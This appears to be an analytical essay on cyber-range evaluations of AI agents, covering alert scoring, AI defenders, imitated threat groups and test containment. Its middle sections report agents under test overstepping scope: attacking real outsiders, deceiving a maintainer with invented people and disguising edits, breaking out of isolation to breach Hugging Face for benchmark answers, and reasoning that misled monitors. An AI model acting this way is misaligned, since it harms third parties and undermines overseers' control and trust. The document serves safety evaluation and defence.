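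Recording alerts doesn't give the agent any reason to avoid triggering them. The record shows how many alerts it triggers when detection has no consequences, which may be far more than it would trigger if it were trying to hide.

A range can instead deduct points for alerts. If stealing the drawing earns 100 points and each alert loses 5, an agent that steals it but sets off 12 alerts scores 40. An agent that fails after three alerts scores −15, which is worse than the 0 it would get for doing nothing. If the penalty is 10 points per alert, the first agent scores −20 despite succeeding. A model that expects to fail can therefore get its best score by giving up, and the ranking of models depends on a penalty that the designer chose arbitrarily. The agent's instructions also have to state the penalty, because otherwise it changes the score without changing the agent's behaviour.

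Counting individual alerts is risky too. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an attacking agent set off 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes. An analyst would treat most of these as one incident, so penalizing each incident makes more sense than penalizing each alert.

The strictest rule ends the attempt at the first alert. For example, suppose an agent makes ten attempts at the pump maker's range and six reach the drawing. One of the six sets off no alert, two reach it within an hour of the first alert, and three take longer.

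| Rule | Successes | Assumption about the company |
|---|---|---|
| Record alerts and continue | 6 of 10 | Nobody ever responds |
| Cut the agent off an hour after the first alert | 3 of 10 | A team responds within an hour |
| End the attempt at the first alert | 1 of 10 | A team responds to every alert at once |

No real team could meet the last assumption, because ordinary employees also set off alerts. Ending attempts early also hides what the agent would have done next. An evaluator who records the time of each alert can calculate all three results from the same ten attempts and plot the completion rate against response time.

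However, the curve describes an agent that didn't know about the cut-off. An agent that knew might work more quietly, or rush for the drawing as soon as it thought somebody had noticed. To find out, the evaluator would have to repeat some attempts with the rule in force.

### Dynamic Cyber Ranges

A fixed network becomes easier to break into as attackers improve. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding defenders that are also AI agents. They used three tiers of infrastructure: two training labs from Hack The Box, a set of open-source networks called MHBench, and two professional exercises from the company CYBER RANGES. One exercise simulates a technology company with about 20 machines. The other is a military intelligence scenario with about 15 machines belonging to a healthcare provider and a government agency.

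Without defenders, Claude Opus 4.5 captured all five flags in the smaller training lab in 77 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 in the larger lab and 67 of 164 across eight MHBench networks, and it eventually took over both professional ranges. The training labs don't allow outsiders to install their own agents, so the researchers could add defenders only to MHBench and the professional ranges.

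Opus 4.6 was the attacker in all the defended tests. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on a customer's own computers. On the professional ranges, the defender had a map of the network, administrator passwords, access to the monitoring system and a 30-minute head start. On MHBench, either an agent guarded a single machine, a separate agent guarded each machine, or one agent with control of the whole network guarded them all.

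| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines, one guarded | 6 of 6 flags | 4 flags | 4 flags |
| MHBench, 6 machines, all guarded | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| MHBench, 30 machines, one guarded | 20 of 30 flags | 18–21 flags | 18–20 flags |
| MHBench, 30 machines, all guarded | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Enterprise range | 11 machines | 6 machines | 11 machines |
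| Military range | 16 machines | 0 | 0 |

The MHBench zeros mostly reflect fast prevention rather than active defence. On the six-machine network, the defenders finished their initial hardening within 15 minutes, while an attacker facing no defenders needed almost 30 to capture the flags. On the 30-machine network, the defenders that guarded everything made every server unreachable, presumably for the company's customers and employees as well as the attacker. The measure doesn't penalise this loss of service, so a defender could get a perfect score by shutting down the whole network.

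A range can avoid this by penalising defenders for the disruption they cause. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) includes a "defence cost" in each defender's score. One agent had the best average score largely because its defence costs were lower than those of two more aggressive agents.

The paper's measure of defensive success on MHBench is also generous. It counts every flag the attacker didn't capture, including the ten on the 30-machine network that the attacker never reached even without a defender. When the defender guarded one database server, the attacker captured the same 20 flags as it had with no defender, but the defender still got credit for preventing 33% of captures.

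On the enterprise range, the Opus 4.6 defender changed all the domain's passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system, found a record of a new administrator password and took over the domain. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues still credit the defender with reducing the number of captured machines from 11 to 6 and increasing the time to compromise from about 4 hours to 12. Both claims are doubtful. One of the two undefended sessions also ended with six machines captured, after some workstations crashed. The paper also dates the theft of the domain's passwords to 4.5 hours into the defended run, so 12 hours seems to be the length of the whole session.

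The alias2-mini run on the same range shows that detection alone can do little to stop an attacker. As the defender, alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, whereas Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But alias2-mini changed no domain passwords, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker captured 11 machines, as many as in the best undefended session.

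The military range is the best example of detection with response. The Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in and failed. It captured no machines, compared with all 16 when the range was undefended, but this comparison exaggerates the defender's effect. Capturing all 16 took about 48 hours over several sessions, and the first session, which lasted a little over four hours, captured only three.

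The attacker also captured nothing when alias2-mini defended the military range, although alias2-mini never noticed the attack and put its firewall rules on the wrong machine. Evidently, a four- or five-hour attack on that range can fail even without an effective defender. It is fairly clear from the logs that Opus 4.6 blocked the attacker, but one run isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

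The abstract's claim that defenders reduced attack success to 0–55% covers only the better defences, and omits alias2-mini's failure on the enterprise range and the set-ups that guarded a single machine. The researchers note that results vary between runs and need statistical evaluation. They also say they probably overestimated how well the defenders detect attacks, because the attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy.

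### Five imitated threat groups

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) used the same two professional ranges to test whether an AI agent can imitate a known hacking group. Opus 4.6 was given instructions drawn from public profiles of five groups: APT28, APT29 and APT44 from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus Group from North Korea. Each imitation attacked both ranges once against each of the two defender models, for a total of 20 runs. The attacker had about five and a half hours, and the defender again had a 30-minute head start. The table shows how many machines the attacker captured.

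| Imitated group | Enterprise, Opus 4.6 defending | Enterprise, alias2-mini defending | Military, Opus 4.6 defending | Military, alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Lazarus Group | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten enterprise runs as compromises and all ten military runs as successful defences or stalemates, but two of the runs don't fit the researchers' own definitions. A compromise requires control of the domain or at least three captured machines. On the enterprise range, the APT44 imitation captured only two machines and got no further than the firewalls. It also captured two on the military range, after the defender's session had ended, and the researchers call that run a marginal defence. Even with these exceptions, the difference between the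 ranges is very large.

The researchers conclude that network layout decided the outcome, whichever group the attacker imitated and whichever model defended, but this is hard to establish from only two networks. They call the enterprise network flat, yet describe it as having seven segments, one more than the military network. The networks also differed in password security. The enterprise network had default passwords on its security software, while the military network had strong passwords and limits on repeated guesses. The researchers found that changing the default passwords was the most effective thing any defender did. Time may also have mattered, since the attackers had far less than the 48 hours that the attacker had needed on the military range without a defender.

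The choice of defender clearly made some difference, though a simple record of wins and losses doesn't show it. On the enterprise range, attackers captured an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended and 9.8 when alias2-mini did. Alias2-mini lost more machines than Opus 4.6 to each of the five imitations.

Early detection didn't predict a successful defense. The fastest detection on the enterprise range took eight minutes, but the attacker still went on to capture all 12 machines. On the military range, one defender never noticed the attacker but lost nothing, because its preventive measures were enough.

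The five groups are also less varied than they sound. All the imitations opened with the same kinds of scanning and password guessing, and none tried the traditional forms of concealment that several of the real groups are known for. The experiment is therefore more like repeated tests of one noisy attacker, and it gives little evidence of how the defenders would cope with a quiet attacker or with newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

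Both papers come from people with a commercial interest in the results. Most of the people who wrote *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* work for Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that makes alias2-mini, and the others work for CYBER RANGES. Staff from both companies also worked on *Synthetic APTs*, which nevertheless declares no competing interests. A joint press release, Alias Robotics' *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026), promotes the fall in attack success "from 100% to 0%" and the company's security platform. Its list of key findings omits the enterprise runs that the attackers won. The papers report alias2-mini's failures in detail, which counts in their favour, but nobody without a stake in the products has yet repeated the experiments.

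### Irregular's evasion scores

Irregular tests evasion, the ability to avoid detection, separately from attacks on whole networks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on the evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%. The challenges are part of a suite of 22 short, well-defined tasks, so the scores don't show whether either model could stay hidden through a long attack while a security team searched for it. Irregular doesn't describe the individual evasion tasks or say which monitoring products they use.

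Astra's score of 52% is an average across evasion tasks, including two it never solved, so it isn't the chance of evading any given defence. Astra solved 20 of the suite's 22 challenges at least once and averaged 100% in the other two areas, so both unsolved challenges must be evasion tasks. Its success rate on the remaining evasion tasks was therefore higher than 52%. If there were eight evasion tasks in total, for example, it would have averaged about 69% on the other six.

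The lack of improvement contrasts with Irregular's long attack scenarios, where Astra did more than twice as well as Sol. Skill at breaking into systems may be growing faster than skill at hiding, which would make a responding security team more valuable. But a few tasks that both models find impossible could also be holding the average down. Results for each task would help show which explanation is right.

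### Standing in for a security team

Human defenders are the most realistic substitute for a company's security team, but they are expensive. Watching twelve attempts as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would take one analyst about 185 hours. Analysts also learn from each attempt, so the twelfth attacker would face a better-prepared defender than the first. An analyst who knows an attack is coming will probably also be more alert than one at the end of an ordinary night shift.

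Large exercises can reduce some of these problems. According to the SANS Institute (2026), 16 international teams took part in the 2026 edition of Locked Shields, a live cyber defence exercise that a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia has run every year since 2010. If an AI attacker faced all 16, an evaluator could see how much the result depends on the defending team. But an annual exercise is too infrequent to test new models, which appear every few months.

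AI defenders cost much less than human teams and can work at any hour. On MHBench, defending a network for an hour cost between $1.31 and $63, depending on the model and the number of agents. But AI defenders can make mistakes that a human team probably wouldn't, such as shutting down every server. They also give the attacker something new to attack. In an early test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, both agents worked from the same machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

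The same researchers argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult because attackers and defenders will improve together. This may keep the test useful for comparing current models, but it makes trends in the scores hard to interpret. A new attacker may score the same against a new defender as the old attacker did against the old one, yet be far more dangerous to companies without an AI defender. To measure the attacker's progress, the evaluator has to keep the defender fixed.

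A simpler program can be a more consistent defender than a language model. The defenders in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* always take the same action when given the same input, though an attacker could succeed by exploiting one predictable weakness. The researchers also ran attacks with and without simulated users on the office machines. Without them, almost every alert comes from the attacker, whereas a real analyst has to distinguish the attack from ordinary activity such as employees mistyping their passwords.

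Recorded alerts are the cheapest and easiest to repeat, but the agent never has to recover from a lost account or a disconnected machine. They are probably the best default for comparing models if the range has simulated users and the evaluator publishes the alert times. The evaluator could add a fixed automated defender to some attempts to test recovery. Human teams could be reserved for a few attempts by the strongest models, mainly to check whether the automated defender responds at a realistic speed and whether people notice attacks that it misses.

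## Containing the test

To find out the most an agent can do, evaluators switch off the model's safeguards and give it tools and convincing targets. These conditions make a containment mistake dangerous, because an agent that reaches real systems will attack them as persistently as it attacks the test targets.

A range test run with the safeguards on would mostly measure the safeguards instead of the model's offensive capability. Anthropic applied its cyber classifiers, programs that block dangerous uses of its public models, to the records of three tests that had gone wrong. The classifiers flagged more than 40% of the agent's turns in each test, including many from before the agent reached the internet, and one flag is enough to end a session.

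Agents under test acted against outsiders in several incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026. At AISI, the agents used internet access that the evaluators had permitted. In tests hosted by Irregular, they used a connection left open by mistake. At OpenAI, they obtained internet access themselves.

### Access that AISI permitted

In July, AISI tested seven models on two ranges in a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some against real people.

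In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only someone's vigilance prevented it.

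No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox, the environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems. ComplexDiscovery rightly distinguishes escaping a sandbox from acting outside a task's scope. AISI had chosen to give the agents internet access from inside the sandbox. It had accepted that risk with weaker models and concedes that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also acted outside the task's scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

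AISI staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models never did in 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, so these figures are a poor guide to how often each model would do this. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Restoring a range's machines between attempts can't remove what an agent has left on outside websites.

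### A connection left open by mistake

The company Irregular hosts tests for several AI developers. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic searched 141,006 past runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. In August it found a seventh, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

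| Model | What went wrong besides the open connection | What the agent did to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The invented target shared its name with a real company | Took credentials and user records, and deleted a user account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No other fault identified | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database |
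| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The agent disabled its own target by accident and couldn't end the run | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details |

The damage was limited partly by luck. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new software to check it for malicious code. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

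OpenAI and Meta had the same trouble. OpenAI confirmed that its models had reached the internet during Irregular tests that were supposed to be isolated. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website, which OpenAI says the model mistook for part of the simulation. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test.

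In August Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which concentrates on the shared name. In the scenario, a malicious employee was trying to reach a company's production database. The agent's instructions included the target's internal addresses, and nearly every run stayed within them. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. At that rate, an evaluator who reads a sample of records by hand will probably never see one.

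### Access that the agents obtained

OpenAI's test in July was closer to what people usually mean by an escape. The company was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyber skills, in an isolated environment with some safeguards reduced (Paubox, 2026). The agents found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

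According to Paubox, the agents had identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the benchmark. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions. They were apparently trying to do well on the test, which did not involve Hugging Face.

OpenAI temporarily slowed its testing and paused work on its next model, Astra, until it could move that work to a more secure environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents, and the same is true of AISI's. But OpenAI had already isolated its test, so preventing another incident like the Hugging Face one will take stronger barriers and someone to notice when one fails.

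### What a contained range needs

Nothing in the pump maker's range requires the internet, so the evaluator should build it with no outside connection. Before each run, the evaluator should test whether any of the ten machines, including the ones the agent is supposed to capture, can reach anything outside. Specifying this in the design document isn't enough, since Anthropic and Irregular each had a mistaken idea of what the other had set up. The range should also run on separate equipment that holds no valuable data and no passwords for other systems, in case an agent does what OpenAI's agents did.

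The agent still needs software, which the evaluator can supply from local copies. If the agent asks for a tool that isn't there, the request fails harmlessly and appears in the logs. The evaluator can then decide whether to add the tool for later runs.

A name invented for a test can match that of a real website. Irregular checked the name of its fictional company but missed the real website, which it describes as not widely known. It now proposes to check names before every run because people constantly register new ones. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that this only directly addresses names registered after the designers built the test. Repeating the same check could easily miss an obscure website again. A shared name does no damage on a sealed network, so the name check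 is best treated as a backup to sealing the network.

Monitoring a range is hard because the agent is supposed to act like an attacker. As Irregular points out, ordinary security tools flag most of what an agent legitimately does in a test. A sealed range makes monitoring easier because any attempt to connect to an outside address is grounds for stopping the run, whatever the reason for it.

An agent's reasoning can mislead monitors that read it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the same monitor caught the internal research model largely because that model had noticed the harm and written about it, so removing the reasoning isn't always better. An evaluator could run the monitor with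 and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm.

The monitor also has to be able to act on its own, because some of a long run will happen while staff are asleep. Anthropic's seven runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic has since introduced a live classifier that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, though it built them with that behaviour in mind.

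Agents also need a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the run going. Anthropic later replayed part of the internal research model's run with an added instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of discovering that its target had gone. An agent with this option may give up on a task it could have solved, so the evaluator should read its reasons before counting the attempt as a failure.

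Finally, the agent needs a written scope that lists the systems it may attack. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents had one. When researchers replayed Mythos 5's run and inserted a reminder of the scope just before a harmful action, the model stopped 90% of the time. It stopped 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns before the action, and never without a reminder. The evaluator should therefore repeat the scope throughout a long run and still assume that the agent may ignore it. The instructions must also be accurate, because telling a connected agent that it has no internet access gives it a reason to treat every real company it finds as part of the simulation.

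### AISI's changes in October

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it promised in August and could resume most of its testing. It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their surroundings. The NCSC helped with the work.

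Under the August plans, staff have to justify internet access for each evaluation, which ranges previously had by default. The new monitoring should be able to flag or block actions outside the task's scope. Designers have to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and extra checks should confirm that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. A range like Zero Energy has no intended route, so that last check can't apply and containment matters even more.

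AISI calls this only the first phase, and some evaluations had yet to resume. In August it had also promised to search its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and to arrange an independent review by METR. No single evaluator can do all of the remaining work. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. AISI wants to work with AI companies to develop better practices, which could later inform formal standards.

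### What isolation costs

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic. An isolated agent can't look up a recently published flaw, fetch an unusual tool or deceive a real supplier. If it fails to steal the pump drawings, the evaluator can't be sure it would also have failed with internet access.

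Designers can put some of this back through simulation. AISI has since tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations where the agent could attack software suppliers, and found that the model did so without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This behaviour is similar to that in the July incident, but there was no real maintainer to deceive. However, simulated suppliers and employees are less varied than real ones, and an agent may find them easier or harder to fool.

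The results on Zero Energy suggest that isolation doesn't necessarily hide a strong model's ability. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run without the internet, building or repairing tools when they needed them. Isolation may have hindered GPT-5.6 Sol more, since a weaker model has more to gain from other people's work. Internet access can inflate scores by letting agents look up solutions, so a higher score with access wouldn't by itself prove the test had become more realistic.

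A middle course is to let the agent reach a short list of approved outside services and block everything else. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Running the same range both fully sealed and with such a list would show how much isolation lowers the scores. I expect the difference to be larger when the budget is too short for an agent to write its own tools.

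### Agents that suspect a simulation

If an agent in a range concludes that nothing around it is real, it is usually right. That conclusion could distort the results in either direction. The agent might take risks that it would avoid in a real company, or it might deliberately do badly because it is being assessed, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reports that recent models have shown and voiced awareness of being evaluated, and warns that this could make evaluations less reliable.

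Some evidence suggests that agents become more reckless when they suspect a situation is fake. Anthropic built a simulated test whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In all of these runs, the model had expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake. But the models were right, and a model that would have continued anyway might well have given the same justification.

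Anthropic tried to separate belief from excuse by replaying the summer's incidents from a chosen point with altered evidence.

| Model | Change to the record | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the target was real | Said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but still acted out of bounds in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the target was on the public internet | Never continued with the original attack |
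| Internal research model | Replaced a real company's details with fake ones | Backed off in none of the replays, down from 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Inserted the thought that the target was real | Backed off in every replay |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing an established business | Acted against the target in 67% of replays, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was forbidden | Acted against it in 23%, mostly just reading |

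The internal research model's beliefs about its surroundings clearly affected its actions. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real and assumed that it had permission, so only evidence about permission changed its behavior. Mythos 5's statements changed long before its actions did. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders without ever calling its surroundings simulated. Suspecting a simulation can therefore make an agent more dangerous, but agents also overstep without that suspicion.

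The sincerity of Mythos 5's suspicion is also doubtful. When separate copies of the model judged the evidence from its run one piece at a time, they attributed 79% of it to real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, leaves uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what they said they believed. OpenAI's statement about what GPT-5.6 Sol believed deserves the same caution.

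The replays have their own weaknesses. The altered records don't perfectly reproduce the original environments, AI models graded most of the results, and an agent that has already misbehaved for hours may continue out of habit. The replays also measure willingness to attack, whereas a range is mainly meant to measure ability. To find out whether suspicion affects completion rates, an evaluator could place two groups of agents in the same sealed range, telling one group that the pump maker is simulated and the other that it is a real company that has authorised the test.

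A more realistic range should arouse less suspicion, but realism is difficult to achieve. In April AISI put an agent in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Greater realism also makes it harder for an agent that escapes the range to recognise a real company. Anthropic notes that ranges commonly include realistic details, so a model can't conclude from a convincing target alone that it has left the test.

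## From a range result to harm in the world

An agent that steals the drawings from the simulated pump maker has harmed nobody. Before an evaluator can conclude that criminals will use the same model to harm real companies, six things have to be true:

1. The model succeeds in the range.
2. The range resembles the networks that attackers target.
3. Attackers can obtain the model without effective safeguards.
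4. They can get into a target and run the whole operation.
5. Defenders don't stop them.
6. The attacks cause more harm than attackers would cause anyway.

An evaluator who is certain of the first premise and 80% confident in each of the other five, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion a probability of about 33% (0.8⁵). This calculation understates the argument's strength, because most of the premises are true of some targets and false of others. A criminal group can try hundreds of companies and needs only a few where every premise holds.

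### From the simulation to a real network

For some models the first premise is now fairly secure. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, succeeded in all twelve attempts on Zero Energy. Criminals may be less skilled than AISI's engineers at getting results out of a model, but AISI told the agent only its objective, and attackers can download several scaffolds for free instead of writing their own.

The second premise is harder to check because somebody has to attack a real network. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this with a large university's cooperation in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in the university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 segments. The researchers scored every valid finding for technical difficulty and severity. For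 the longest agent runs, they compared only the first ten hours with the professionals' work. Two of the agents used ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold, in which one model directs several others.

| Competitor | Valid findings | Total score | Place among 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 111.4 | 1st |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 95.2 | 2nd |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 | 7th |
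| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 | 11th |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 23.6 | 14th |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15th |

The abstract mentions ARTEMIS's second place and a price of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the version that came second cost $59 an hour, and the $18 version came seventh.

The study also shows that a simple test can be a poor predictor of performance on a real network. On Cybench, a public set of CTFs, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university's network, GPT-5's score was almost three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. A range might have predicted this gap better because, like a real network, it requires an agent to keep track of many machines, but the researchers didn't run one.

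Real networks also contain oddities that range designers wouldn't think of, which can help or hinder an agent. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical control page, but ARTEMIS, which works by typing commands, missed it. Both versions of ARTEMIS, however, broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers refused to load its page. With enough hints, the GPT-5 version found four flaws that it had missed, including the one behind the control page. Like the agents in AgentCyberRange, it had more trouble noticing a weakness than exploiting it.

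AISI came close to real conditions in a different way when it searched its own cloud platform, where one model found the five-step route for under £150. Over two weeks, staff attacked a separate copy of the platform that had the same defences but no real data. They tried three methods: having a model review the source code, letting an agent probe the system on its own, and having a security researcher approve each of the model's actions. The code review produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or wrong, and AISI's most experienced engineers had to spend time sorting them. Both of the other methods found the five-step route.

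AISI says that linking several weaknesses in this way is similar to what its ranges test. This is good evidence for the second premise, because nobody had designed the route and people use the platform for their work. However, the agent started with an ordinary researcher's access, which an outsider would first have to steal. The £150 also covers only tokens, not the work of the engineers who set up the test and checked the results.

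The best evidence against the second premise comes from 2025 models. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on directed tasks but worse in a more realistic setting with less direction. SC Media describes a real case from the same research in which an agent worked for an hour, made about 500 tool calls and found no way in. A human analyst searched more widely and had full access within about five minutes. Range designers who make the right machine too easy to find would miss this weakness. The gap has probably narrowed, given that the Astra models needed no direction on a network without a planted route.

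### Getting a model without safeguards

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) separates an attacker's chance of success when using a model's abilities from the chance of getting access to those abilities. The researchers asked their experts to estimate only the first. Range results also cover only the first, because evaluators turn the safeguards off.

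Safeguards on the leading companies' models have improved. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A persistent person could still get an answer to a single question, but an attack on a network takes hundreds of requests, and a monitoring system may need to recognise only one of them to end the session.

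Attackers can get around a model's safeguards by giving it a false story or dividing the attack into tasks that look harmless. Whether a model refuses also depends on the scaffold. In the university test, Anthropic's Claude Code refused the task, but ARTEMIS used the same Claude model and met no refusals. Attackers can also steal someone else's access. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the security firm Mandiant dealt with several cases this year in which intruders ran AI models on their victims' accounts, sometimes at a cost of more than $100,000 a day. A stolen account hides who is using the model and leaves the victim with the bill, though the model's safeguards remain in place.

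Open-weight models are the most serious problem for anyone relying on safeguards, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own computers. Safeguards on closed models therefore mostly delay attackers until open-weight models are as capable.

### Running the operation

The pump maker's range starts with access to a salesperson's laptop. Real criminals have to get that access, keep the agent working, recognise whether it has succeeded, and find a buyer for the drawings. Some buy stolen access, as the group in the pump maker's threat model did, so the first step needn't require hacking skill. It is less clear whether people with little skill can manage the other steps.

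AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to study this in a randomised trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. Half had access to AI tools, with models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had none. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three complete attack chains in a test environment.

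AI access made no statistically significant difference to most results. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Novices who finished were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference wasn't significant either. The models helped novices most with the first questions, which suggests they mainly helped people get started.

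The trial used models with their safeguards on, so it tested the third and fourth premises together. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. A trial with the safeguards off might have shown more uplift.

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, which were available in April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the original trial, people using a chatbot spent up to eight hours on these challenges, and almost none solved the harder ones.

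The researchers ran the agents themselves, so they did not fully test the claim in the title. A novice might not know how to restart a stuck process, or might believe an agent that wrongly reported success. The researchers also used newer models and replaced a chatbot with an agent, so the results don't show which change mattered more. One model saved time and money by using what another had left behind on the target, so some time and cost figures may be too low. Repeating the trial with new novices, agents and freshly reset targets would settle most of these doubts.

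*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that novices would do as well. Many teams planned to work alongside an AI but handed it whole tasks when they ran short of time. This worked well for experts, who wrote detailed prompts, but novices' poor prompts led to mistakes. The RAND agents needed so little instruction that prompting skill may soon matter less for simple targets. The later stages of a crime, such as selling the drawings without getting caught, still depend on people.

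### Getting past the defenders

None of this work measures how often a real security team would have stopped the agent. In the university test, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, the IT staff knew about the attacks and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. Their results show what an agent can find in a real network when its defenders cooperate.

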